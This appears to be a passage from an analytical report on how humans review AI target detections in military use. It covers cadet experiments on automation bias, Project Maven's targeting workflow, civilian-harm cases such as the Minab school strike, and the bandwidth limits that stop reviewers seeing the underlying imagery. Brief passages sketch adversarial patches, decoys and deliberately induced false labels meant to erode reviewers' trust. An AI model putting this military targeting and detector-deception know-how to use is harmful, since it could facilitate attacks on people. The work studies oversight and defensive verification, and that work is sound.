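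After answering, a cadet usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and decided at random whether the advice was right. The cadet then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it.

The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which people could work out the correct answer by eye.

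| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Kahn and colleagues count the second row as automation bias and the third as algorithm aversion. They conclude that cadets over-rely on AI less often than the public does, but are just as likely to reject good advice.

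The first conclusion is well supported. The percentages in the table include rounds with correct advice, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice, they estimated from their model that cadets switched to it 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2% of the time (15.0 to 21.3).

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but say they can't prove this. The cadets did the task three years after the public, when AI tools were more familiar. They also all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, knowledge of AI, trust in it and practice scores, but not for nationality or the year of the survey.

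The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret because they seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 524 rounds with AI advice if every round were counted, and the table has 516. A cadet who was already right and got the same answer from the AI would therefore count as averse, despite having no reason to switch.

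Roughly excluding the rounds in which cadets' first answers were already right makes a large difference. The advice would have been right in about 258 of their 516 rounds. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly. If their first answers were equally good here, about 199 of those 258 rounds needed no change. Cadets would then have refused about 30 of the remaining 59 corrections. These numbers are only approximate because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest that cadets who were wrong took good advice about half the time.

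The public identified only 52% of aircraft correctly during practice, so they probably had more errors to correct. Similar percentages in the table therefore don't show that the two groups were equally distrustful.

Cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a person or a machine. They changed 8.5% of their answers after advice from a well-tested adviser and 4.6% after advice from one still in testing. The rates for AI and human advice were almost the same, at 6.5% and 6.1%. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-placed trust, which is reasonable for ordinary errors because testing usually makes a system more reliable. But in the experiment, well-tested advice was no more likely to be right, and a reviewer could not tell from a good test record whether an opponent had since found a way to fool the detector.

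### What answering first does to the measurement

The West Point participants gave an answer for each aircraft before seeing any advice, so the researchers could identify those who had been right and then changed to a wrong answer. A test that shows the picture and the machine's answer together can only compare average error rates with and without the aid.

But answering first also makes people less willing to follow the advice, as it did when Kunar's students saw correct marks. So the 8.3% would probably have been higher if the advice had come with the picture.

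Nor does the count of people who switched include every wrong final answer. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, and *s* the share of those that people abandon when wrong advice contradicts them. If people whose first answer was wrong keep it when the machine agrees, the share of wrong final answers in rounds with wrong advice is

*E* = (1 − *a*) + *as*.

Only the second term, *as*, counts as automation bias. If *a* is the cadets' practice score of 77% and *as* is the model's 8.3%, *E* is about 31%. Roughly 23 of those percentage points come from people who were already wrong and whose answers the machine then supported. Without that support, some of them might have noticed the mistake on a second look.

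The experiment can't show how many would have done so, because people who received no advice had no chance to change their answers. It also can't rule out that some of those who switched to wrong advice just had second thoughts. Letting people reconsider without advice would have provided the missing comparison and added only a few seconds to each of those rounds.

Kahn and colleagues also point out that their design covers only *errors of commission*, in which someone acts on wrong guidance. It doesn't cover *errors of omission*, such as passing over a launcher because the detector drew no box around it. Low rates of switching to wrong advice therefore don't show that cadets would search carefully when the detector marked nothing.

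### A replica of a targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, is by far the largest of the three studies. Published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, it covers two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, about 25 times as many people as the two rounds of the Australian study combined. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the researchers' project as an experimental survey that places military personnel in simulated decisions.

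Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract of a study in which researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting. The abstract reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced this aversion.

Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the personnel were less ready to approve a strike based on the system's information than one based on information from human intelligence officers. More detailed information eliminated the gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky calls this a single study with "clear limitations".

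A difference in approval rates shows which source people prefer, but not how well they catch its errors. In a hypothetical case, officers approve 90% of mistaken recommendations from human analysts and 80% of mistaken ones from software. They are more averse to the software, but they still approve most of its mistakes. To find out whether the software misleads them, researchers would need to know which recommendations were wrong and how the same officers would judge the evidence without any recommendation.

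Being more cautious about machine recommendations isn't necessarily a mistake either. If a strike would harm many civilians, a reviewer may reasonably want stronger evidence from an unfamiliar system than from a colleague they can question. Whether this caution prevents errors or only delays correct decisions depends on how often each source is wrong.

The effect of the added detail is more relevant to overlays. According to the abstract, explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", and a reviewer who can see why the software chose a target can check those reasons. But under deception, the detail may be false or irrelevant. An explanation of why a detector classified a wooden decoy as a launcher might accurately cite the decoy's length, outline and position beside a road. A reviewer could check each one and become more confident in the wrong target. A useful follow-up would add the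 same detail to recommendations the researchers know are wrong and count how many more of them people approve.

These results contrast with reports of operators in Gaza approving recommendations within seconds, although Kahn and colleagues think initial reports of this kind were probably incorrect. The survey results and the reports could both be true, since someone answering a survey has no queue of targets waiting and may take extra care because researchers are studying their decisions.

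### Analysts, long shifts and opponents

None of these studies was designed to test trained imagery analysts. Only four of the 81 Australian cadets had combat experience, and only ten had operated a remote weapon, in training or on a mission. The cadets were also new to the software, whereas an analyst may have used the same detector for months.

The cadets also worked only briefly. The Australian clips totalled about four minutes, and the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. Neither test could show how people respond to labels or advice after hundreds of empty frames. Late in a long shift, accepting a label takes less effort than disputing it. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend longer experiments with more time pressure, more people and objects in each scene, and more serious consequences for mistakes.

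In both cadet experiments, researchers rather than an opponent decided when the machine would be wrong. The closest match to a patch that changes an object's label is an incorrect label on the clear Australian footage. Cadets shown incorrect labels on that footage were right 75.9% of the time, compared with 78.2% with no label. This is mildly encouraging for mislabelled objects that a person can see well, but it provides little evidence about decoys or hidden targets.

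The cadets' loss of trust after one visible mistake suggests another way to attack the system. An opponent could cause a few obvious errors, such as making the detector repeatedly label a bus as a tank, so that reviewers begin to ignore correct labels elsewhere. The unannotated picture would help a reviewer reject the label on the bus, but not decide how far to trust the detector on the next frame.

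## Project Maven: reviewing detections at the pace of a campaign

The Australian cadets judged 12 clips each and had no other tasks. Users of the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform, may have to check hundreds of detections in a shift during a campaign. Project Maven began in 2017, when US drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Public accounts explain fairly well how a detection becomes a target, but contain much less about what the reviewer can see when deciding whether the detection is right.

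### From a yellow box to a nominated target

The Maven Smart System, built mainly by the software company Palantir, puts the output of Maven's detectors on a map with radar, intercepted signals and other intelligence. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the sequence from detection to strike. Detectors search live satellite or drone video, and a possible target appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. People are responsible for checking the label. The user can then select the detection, compare available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result on a video feed.

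Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has demonstrated how users nominate a detection as a target. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes his instructions for moving a detection into the targeting workflow: "left click, right click, left click". The software then generates courses of action. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that these cover the direction of attack and the munitions to use.

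Time to strike, distance and fuel help a user decide how to attack an object, but not with the earlier step of judging whether its label is right. CSIS says the system makes checking labels "quick and straightforward" and lets users move easily between types of sensor. Stanley said in his demonstration that users can select and deselect types of data. Neither account makes clear whether a user can click on a yellow box and open the same frame without it, or whether the commander who approves the strike sees the same picture the first reviewer saw.

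The errors a reviewer could catch depend on how much of the image they see. A small crop around a detection may be enough to reject a wrong label, but it would leave out a launcher 200 m away that the model had not marked.

Some approvals may also take place on a very small screen. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports trials in which a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. Palantir representatives also described a case in which the software messaged an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. That pilot is approving a target that other people and programs have already chosen, and may have no practical way to examine the original video.

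### Five thousand targets a day

Most public figures on Maven's scale come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), citing an interview with her, reports that more than 179 data feeds flow into the system. Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, programs such as Anthropic's Claude that read and write text. With them, the number rose to 5,000.

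These numbers measure what the system can process, and neither GZERO Media nor CSIS says how many of the targets people examined or rejected. According to CSIS, an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

The fivefold gain probably doesn't come from better detection. A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that language models can absorb thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. A reviewer might then read that a convoy is forming, which the language model inferred from boxes drawn by another program. If an opponent had hidden two of the vehicles or added five decoys, the summary would include the error, and the reviewer could find it only by tracing the detections back to the video.

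Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first, then came to trust it and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared. He had little insight into why the software had flagged them. This is one man's experience, and GZERO Media doesn't say whether any of the targets he accepted were wrong or what checks followed. But the experiments on soldiers' deference did not test people who had used a system long enough to stop doubting it.

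CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. Its strongest evidence is an assessment of exercises held in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. But CSIS gives no error rate for either cell, so the comparison doesn't show whether the smaller cell was as good at rejecting false targets.

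### What an extra minute would cost

If reviewers spent one extra minute looking at the unannotated picture for each of 5,000 targets a day, they would add about 83 hours of work daily. Four reviewers on duty around the clock could keep up if they never took a break. With three, the queue would grow by 680 targets a day.

The burden of 83 hours depends on the size of the staff. Split among a cell of 20, it comes to a little over four hours each, about a third of a 12-hour shift, compared with two and a half minutes each in a cell of 2,000. An organisation that uses automation to cut its staff by 99% will therefore find the extra minute hard to spare, although the automation saved far more time than the check would use. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, says that before such systems existed, people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Some of the time saved on gathering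 could go to checking.

The table shows how the added work falls if only some targets get the extra look. The second row uses 1,000 targets because US forces struck more than that number in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

| Targets given an extra look each day | At 1 minute each | At 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 83 hours | 833 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 167 hours |
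| 250 (5%) | 4 hours | 42 hours |
| 50 (1%) | 50 minutes | 8 hours |

In a minute, a reviewer can study the inside of a box and look over the ground around it. That is probably too little time to compare the image with others, which can expose a decoy or a forgery. Reviewers have time for those comparisons on only a small share of targets.

Choosing that share by lowest confidence score works for ordinary errors but can miss manipulated detections, which can have high scores. Choosing by consequence avoids this weakness, since the number of people living next to the target does not depend on the confidence score. A random sample of the remaining cases would give some idea of how often high-scoring detections are wrong.

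Reviewers would spend all of these hours on places the detector had marked. To find targets it missed, they would need more time to review a separate sample of unmarked imagery.

### The vehicle near Barisha

On the night in 2019 when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, a man named Barakat was riding home with two friends through the village of Barisha. The three had been working at an olive press, according to Shabibi (2026), *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an investigation for the Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars. Most US surveillance was trained on the compound, about 300 m away, and people had overlooked the vehicle. Maven detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed the two friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

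The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi (2026) says in *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the investigation, that the software's role became public only with Manson's book in 2026.

On this account, the detector correctly identified a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was to treat the people inside as a threat. An unannotated picture would also have shown a vehicle driving near a raid at night, but probably not who was in it or why they were there, so removing the box after the detection would have changed little. Without the detector, the commander might never have known about the vehicle. That would have spared these three men, but it could have endangered the raiding force if the vehicle had been carrying fighters.

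The investigation doesn't say how long the commander had, whether anyone followed the vehicle on video first, or what else they knew about it. A reviewer could have used earlier footage to see where the vehicle came from, but there may not have been any because most cameras were pointed at the compound.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Most cases can't be examined even this closely, because the number of US strikes that Maven has aided is classified. Shabibi therefore compared civilian harm in Somalia before and after December 2017, when, according to Manson, the software arrived at an airbase used by US special forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures from the Intercept version.

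| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths reflects the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 or so reflect more deaths per strike. The increase from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could easily be due to chance, since it corresponds to about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 or more of the 153 later ones.

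The Intercept cautions against blaming the software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. That could have increased the number of strikes and the harm from each, even if people read imagery the same way as before. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases to draw conclusions.

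The conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia is sound. However, the headline links the introduction of AI to a rise in deaths, which could be read as a stronger claim than the numbers support. Better detection might have prevented some deaths while looser rules caused more, or it might have supplied more targets to strike. A national total can't separate these effects.

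### An old picture of Minab

On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Lawmakers demanded the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry in July, Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The inquiry was still unpublished in October, so most of what is known about it comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Bloomberg later reported that the Pentagon would not release the report until after 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

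The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's investigation, says that US databases had listed the site for years as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the compound by about 2017. Images from the following year showed brightly painted structures and a football field.

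The New York Times had found that targeting officials relied on satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. But commercial pictures already showed the football field by early 2019, seven years before the strike. The summary does not explain this mismatch. The image may have been older than estimated, or too coarse to show what had changed.

An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that later reviews of the building also left the database unchanged. US Army Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau says in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* that people validated the strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. His opinion piece appeared in June 2026, before the Bloomberg investigation.

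None of these accounts describes a false box or label on the image, or any attempt by Iran to deceive a detector. An unannotated copy of the old image would have shown the same outdated view of the compound, and even a careful reviewer could have agreed with the target record. The reviewer needed a recent image, or at least a clear warning about the age of the old one.

According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the officials said that some staff at US Central Command, which conducted the strike, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News likewise says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided to attack the school. Fecteau thinks AI was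 not the likely source of the failure and blames flawed intelligence.

These accounts are compatible. Software can work as designed and still let errors through if its users believe it performs a check that it doesn't. In the simulated drone flights, pilots whose alerts sometimes missed failures caught fewer failures than pilots with no alerts. At Minab, staff may have treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the record was current.

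Other safeguards were missing too. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams and that nobody from them reviewed the site. It also reports that Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target-list work that used to take hours. Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found anomalies.

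A review limited to low-confidence detections would probably have missed Minab, since the database had listed the site as military for years, but a rule based on the age of the evidence would have selected it. Software can easily flag every target whose newest image is more than a year old, and a reviewer could then spend ten minutes looking for a newer one. If that applied to 50 of 1,000 targets, the searches would take about eight hours in total, spread across the whole staff. This is a case for marking the image's date on the screen.

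### Machine-first search and access to the evidence

Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, wants the military to rely much more on detectors. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) proposes that software should search imagery first by default. Analysts would scan by hand only where a case demands it, and would have to justify doing so. The paper appears on the site of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, but is presented as her personal work.

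Pierson's best argument is the volume of imagery. In 2022, the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. Keeping up with that one company's satellites would take about 31,000 analysts working every day. Without a detector, most images would go unseen, including those showing launchers that nobody had tried to hide. Pierson adds that rivals such as China already use software for continuous monitoring, so an American force that waits for people to search the imagery would decide later and with less information.

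Pierson writes that opponents modify their equipment and use deception, that models trained on fixed datasets may quickly become obsolete, and that detections used for targeting need validation across different sensors and conditions. She proposes continuous retraining, which should help against a known patch or decoy but leaves a period when only the opponent knows about a new one.

She also cites radiology, where she says AI is most effective when software makes the first pass and doctors make the diagnosis. But in experiments, radiologists missed more cancers when software wrongly called an X-ray normal, and US rules for mammography software require radiologists to read the images unaided before they see the software's marks. Radiology supports using software as a second reader at least as well as it supports letting software go first. However, an unaided first reading is practical for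 mammograms because each patient has only a few images, unlike a day's satellite imagery.

The first argument for letting reviewers inspect the evidence is that commanders are responsible for targeting decisions. Fecteau cites Army doctrine under which they remain the final authority for approving targets and accepting risk, but a commander who can see only a label and a confidence score cannot judge that risk. Fecteau, who defends AI-assisted targeting, warns that operators may increasingly validate the model's logic instead of challenging it independently. Manson makes a similar point about speed, saying that the ability to verify or cross-check is quietly eroding even though commanders still make the final call.

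Existing rules may not guarantee access to the unannotated imagery. Fecteau describes the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 as an attempt to regulate certain AI-enabled systems when the technology was much less advanced. The directive deals with autonomy in weapon systems, and it is unclear how far it applies to a platform on which people nominate and approve targets.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Pierson objects to people searching imagery that software could search faster. She wants them to spend their time on judgement, which includes opening the frame behind a nominated target. The two sides would still disagree about which cases justify the extra time, and about whether to require the check at all, since Pierson wants commanders held accountable for outcomes, not process.

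That approach requires someone to determine the outcomes. After Barisha, the military rejected the survivor's claim and never released its second review. After Minab, the Pentagon held back its report for months. A record of what each reviewer saw is one of the few things anyone can check when outside investigators can't tell which strikes used AI and the military itself may not learn for years that a target was wrong.

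Maven could link each nomination to the unmarked frame, its date and the frames before and after it. Reviewers would spend time on the link only if they opened it. This would require storage and, for a soldier approving a target by phone, enough bandwidth to send the picture.

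## Sending pictures over weak links at the tactical edge

A soldier approving a target by phone can inspect the frame it came from only if a radio link can deliver that frame. At the *tactical edge*, where forward units and aircraft have little computing power and weak or interrupted communications, the link often can't. A drone may therefore run the detector on board and send only the results. According to ImpleoTV's documentation, detections can be sent as a stand-alone stream without video, and a viewing program can plot them on a map. A reviewer who receives only this stream can't hide the marks to inspect the original image.

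### What the links can carry

Engineers estimate what a radio link can do with a *link budget*, which adds up the gains and losses between transmitter and receiver to find how strong the signal will be on arrival. In open air, doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter. Shannon's formula then gives the highest possible data rate,

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *B* is the width of the channel in hertz, *S* the received signal power and *N* the noise power. In a 25 kHz channel, with a signal ten times as strong as the noise, the limit is about 86 kbit/s. A jammer that raises the noise tenfold lowers the limit to 25 kbit/s, and one that raises it a hundredfold lowers it to 3.4 kbit/s.

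Real radios stay below the limit. Berg (2015), in *NATO Narrowband Waveform (NBWF)*, simulated NATO's standard for ground radios in a 25 kHz channel at 20 kbit/s. All the radios in a network share that rate, so 25 radios using it equally would each average 0.8 kbit/s before overhead. Relaying a message through another radio uses the channel again, so the network carries less as the radios spread out.

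Bittium's *Waveforms for Tactical Communications* (2026), a manufacturer's brochure, lists user data rates of at most 12.4 kbit/s in one mode and up to about 1 Mbit/s in a faster one. Shephard Media's *NATO adopts high-data-rate waveform for tactical communications* describes a newer NATO standard that also reaches 1 Mbit/s. Satellite services such as Iridium Certus fall between these rates. *Streamlined Hybrid Annotation Framework using Scalable Codestream for Bandwidth-Restricted UAV Object Detection* (El Khoury, Godelaine and colleagues, 2024) models drone links over such services at 22, 88 and 176 kbit/s.

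These limits affect more than small units on foot. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, smaller US Navy ships shared satellite channels of 56 kbit/s, according to the National Research Council's *C4ISR for Future Naval Strike Groups* (2006). Satellite capacity has grown since then, and large drones with dedicated links routinely stream video. The problem is worst for small drones, ground units and anyone under jamming.

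### Reasons to transmit less

Links that resist jamming usually carry less data. Link 16, which NATO forces use to exchange tracks and orders, uses a wide band of frequencies but carries too little data for high-quality video. In a sponsored article from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, interviewee Stearn calls this a deliberate trade-off. Stearn expects operators facing an enemy with strong electronic warfare to base decisions more on fused data than on video. The National Research Council warned that an opponent could easily deny the Navy some of its links, especially commercial satellite channels.

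Transmitting can also reveal where the transmitter is. A burst lasting a fraction of a second gives direction-finding receivers much less signal to measure than several minutes of imagery. Shorter transmissions also use less energy, but onboard detection saves energy overall only if that saving exceeds what the computer uses, which is not guaranteed on a small drone.

Satellite time can be expensive as well. *Bandwidth limited object recognition in high resolution imagery* (2017) gives costs of up to $1 per megabyte. At that rate, an uncompressed high-definition frame would cost about $6 to send.

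### Detectors on the aircraft

Several military systems already process imagery on board. Janes' *JAIC smart sensor plays key role in USAF advanced ISR pod prototype* describes Agile Condor, a sensor pod for the US Air Force's MQ-9 drone that uses video-processing software from the Pentagon's former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Sentient Vision's ViDAR searches for objects from the much smaller ScanEagle drone. Sentient's acting chief executive, Mark Palmer, says in the trade feature *Artificial Intelligence* that the link back to the ground is the biggest challenge for drones today. Published data rates support his claim, although his company sells a product that addresses the problem.

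SPIE's *Improved aerial surveillance using onboard image processing* notes that high-resolution cameras on the small drones used in Iraq and Afghanistan would have produced more data than their links could carry. The pictures would also have taken people longer to analyse.

Onboard detectors can produce a lot of data themselves. *Drone-based monitoring on the edge using a high-resolution payload* (Camarlinghi, Michelozzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that processes three frames a second and can detect an average of 200 targets in each. If every detection took 200 bytes, the records alone would need 960 kbit/s, nearly all of a 1 Mbit/s link. On a slower link, the software would have to drop some detections, merge repeated ones or report less often.

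### One frame at 64 kbit/s

A rate of 64 kbit/s is about three times that of Berg's narrowband radios and well below that of the fastest tactical links. At that rate, a colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels at 24 bits per pixel, or about 50 million bits, takes 13 minutes to send. The table compares this frame with smaller transmissions. All times assume that nobody else is using the link and nothing has to be sent twice.

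| What is sent | At 20 kbit/s | At 64 kbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | What a remote reviewer might catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection record, 200 bytes | 0.08 s | 0.025 s | 0.002 s | An impossible position or speed |
| Image chip, 256 × 256 pixels, 8-bit | 26 s | 8 s | 0.5 s | A wrong label, some false objects |
| Colour frame, compressed 120-fold | 21 s | 6.5 s | 0.4 s | The larger hidden targets |
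| Colour frame, compressed tenfold | 4 min | 78 s | 5 s | Most hidden targets that a person could see in the original |
| Colour frame, uncompressed | 41 min | 13 min | 50 s | The same, and faint traces of editing |

A reviewer who has only the record might question a "truck" in the middle of a lake or a tank moving at 200 km/h. They would not catch a wooden decoy launcher parked beside a road, or a bus that the detector had labelled as a launcher.

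Video adds movement, which can help expose a decoy or show a vehicle that the detector marks in some frames and misses in others. But sending the uncompressed frames at 30 a second would need about 1.5 Gbit/s. The US DOD's *Unmanned Systems Interoperability Profile (USIP) 1* (2008) required new drone systems to keep video compression below "28/56:1". Even at 56:1, high-definition video would need about 27 Mbit/s, more than 400 times the capacity of the 64 kbit/s link.

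Slow links can also lose part of a picture. Berg's simulated network deleted packets after 60 seconds to stop old traffic from clogging it. At 20 kbit/s, a radio can send 1.2 million bits in that time, but the frame compressed tenfold is 5 million bits. If a program queued the whole frame at once, about three-quarters of it would expire before transmission. To send the whole frame, the program would have to queue it gradually over at least four minutes.

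### What a chip leaves out

Sending an image chip is a natural compromise. According to ImpleoTV's list, the video standard's detection record has one field for an embedded chip and another for the address of a chip stored elsewhere. With the chip, the reviewer can compare the label with the object and may notice a garish patch on its roof.

But a chip shows little ground. At 5.6 cm per pixel, 256 pixels span about 14 m, so the Soviet launcher in the Air Force radar test would nearly fill the chip. Wheel tracks, a fuel truck or a nearby school would be outside it. A chip twice as wide and twice as high would show more of the surroundings but take four times as long to send, about 33 seconds.

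Chips save less time when there are many detections. Ten uncompressed chips take 82 seconds to send at 64 kbit/s, slightly longer than the whole colour frame compressed tenfold. If the drone compresses the chips tenfold as well, about 95 of them take as long as the compressed frame. In a busy scene, sending the frame may make more sense.

The more serious limitation is that chips are cut only for objects the detector finds. If it misses a launcher, the reviewer sees the launcher only if it happens to fall inside another object's chip. Mobility Engineering's *Eyes In The Sky* describes military drone software that tracks targets and sends pictures of them instead of full frames. One of the people behind the software gives the example of a commander who wants to know whether there are armed enemies over a hill. A picture of a gunman would answer the question, but receiving no picture would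 not show that the hill was clear.

Qi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are*, measured this blind spot on 1,610 drone images of civilian scenes. They counted objects as tiny if they covered fewer than 256 pixels, the area of a 16 by 16 square. In one arrangement, the sender transmitted only regions where its detector had a confidence of at least 0.25, and a second detector examined them on arrival. At about 0.2 bits per pixel, 41.5% of all tiny objects were lost because the sender had not transmitted the regions containing them, more than were lost to compression and the receiving detector's errors combined.

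Nobody in those scenes was trying to evade the software. If an adversarial patch lowered a truck's score from 0.9 to 0.1, the sender would leave out the region containing the truck. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 kept more regions but also used more data and left more tiny objects too degraded for the receiver to find.

Qi and colleagues propose ranking regions by how many correct detections each is likely to contain per byte. A small region with a doubtful detection can then be worth sending because it takes so few bytes. For equal accuracy on tiny objects, this method used 42.4% fewer bits than the best-tuned version of the threshold method. But across objects of all sizes it used 25.4% more, because it tended to drop large regions when few bits were available, so a system that uses it to find distant trucks might miss nearby ones.

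The method also can't compensate for an onboard detector that barely registers some objects. In a picture of a crowd, it left out a region containing 35 tiny objects because the detector had found only 11, all with scores below 0.04. Sending that region at low quality would have taken 1.8 kilobytes, or less than a quarter of a second at 64 kbit/s.

How the display treats the missing ground also matters. Qi and colleagues fill it with flat grey, so a reviewer can at least see that there is no picture there. *Adaptive Data Transport Mechanism for UAV Surveillance Missions in Lossy Environments* (2024) reports good detection when a drone sends as little as 5% of the image, especially with interpolation, which generally means estimating missing values from known ones. That may be enough to track known objects, but a reviewer looking for hidden ones could mistake estimated ground for ground the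 camera had shown to be empty.

### What compression removes

Full frames show what chips leave out, but heavy compression damages small objects most. When Qi and colleagues compressed whole frames to 0.2 bits per pixel, the detector's average precision fell by one-fifth across all object sizes, from 22.9% to 18.3%, and by nearly half for tiny objects, from 8.7% to 4.6%. This is the 120-fold compression in the table, so a frame that arrives in 6.5 seconds may no longer show a distant vehicle clearly.

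Compression harms detection in thermal pictures in the same way. In *Lost in Compression* (2022), Bhowmik, Barker and colleagues compressed infrared street scenes with JPEG and ran three detectors on them. At a quality setting of 50, where files shrank to about a fifth of their original size, the best detector's mean average precision fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. At a setting of 5, it fell to 0.11. Training the detector on equally compressed pictures raised it to 0.61, but even after training, the three detectors lost about 35% of their precision on small objects and 19% on medium ones.

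Both studies tested software, so they don't show how much a person would miss. They do suggest that a reviewer who can't see a vehicle in a heavily compressed frame shouldn't take that as proof that the onboard detector was wrong, because the detector had a better picture.

JPEG loses detail when it rounds numbers. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a set number and rounds the result. If the divisor is 20, a strong pattern with a value of 93 becomes 4.65, which rounds to 5, and the receiver restores it as 100. A faint pattern with a value of 7 becomes 0.35, which rounds to 0, so the receiver can't recover it.

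The traces of a forgery, such as mismatched sensor noise, are often faint patterns that compression can remove while leaving a pasted aircraft easy to see. Compression also adds its own patterns, such as visible borders between blocks, which an analyst could mistake for signs of editing.

An uncompressed chip preserves its noise but contains little of the surrounding picture to compare that noise with. For forensic work, the drone needs to sign the original file and keep it.

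### A small picture of the whole scene

A drone can send a low-resolution frame along with its chips. Qi and colleagues tested a frame at a quarter of the original resolution, which took 0.019 bits per pixel. For a 1920 by 1080 frame, that is about 40,000 bits, which take 0.6 seconds to send at 64 kbit/s. Sending one every minute would use 1% of the link's capacity.

The small picture shows the chip's surroundings, so a reviewer might see that the "launcher" stands in a bus station or among houses. The picture won't reveal most small hidden targets, since an object 16 pixels wide shrinks to 4, but a large aircraft left unmarked on a runway might still be visible.

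In Qi and colleagues' tests, sending this picture used more data than it saved for the receiving software, so engineers who judge a system only by its detector would probably leave it out. Qi and colleagues treat it as an option for human operators.

### Full resolution on request

A reviewer who sees something doubtful can ask for a better picture. *Bandwidth limited object recognition in high resolution imagery* mentions operators who start with a low-resolution image and request more detail in chosen places. El Khoury and colleagues automated much of this process for emergency work. They used JPEG 2000, a format that lets software extract either a small version of the whole picture or full-resolution tiles from the same file.

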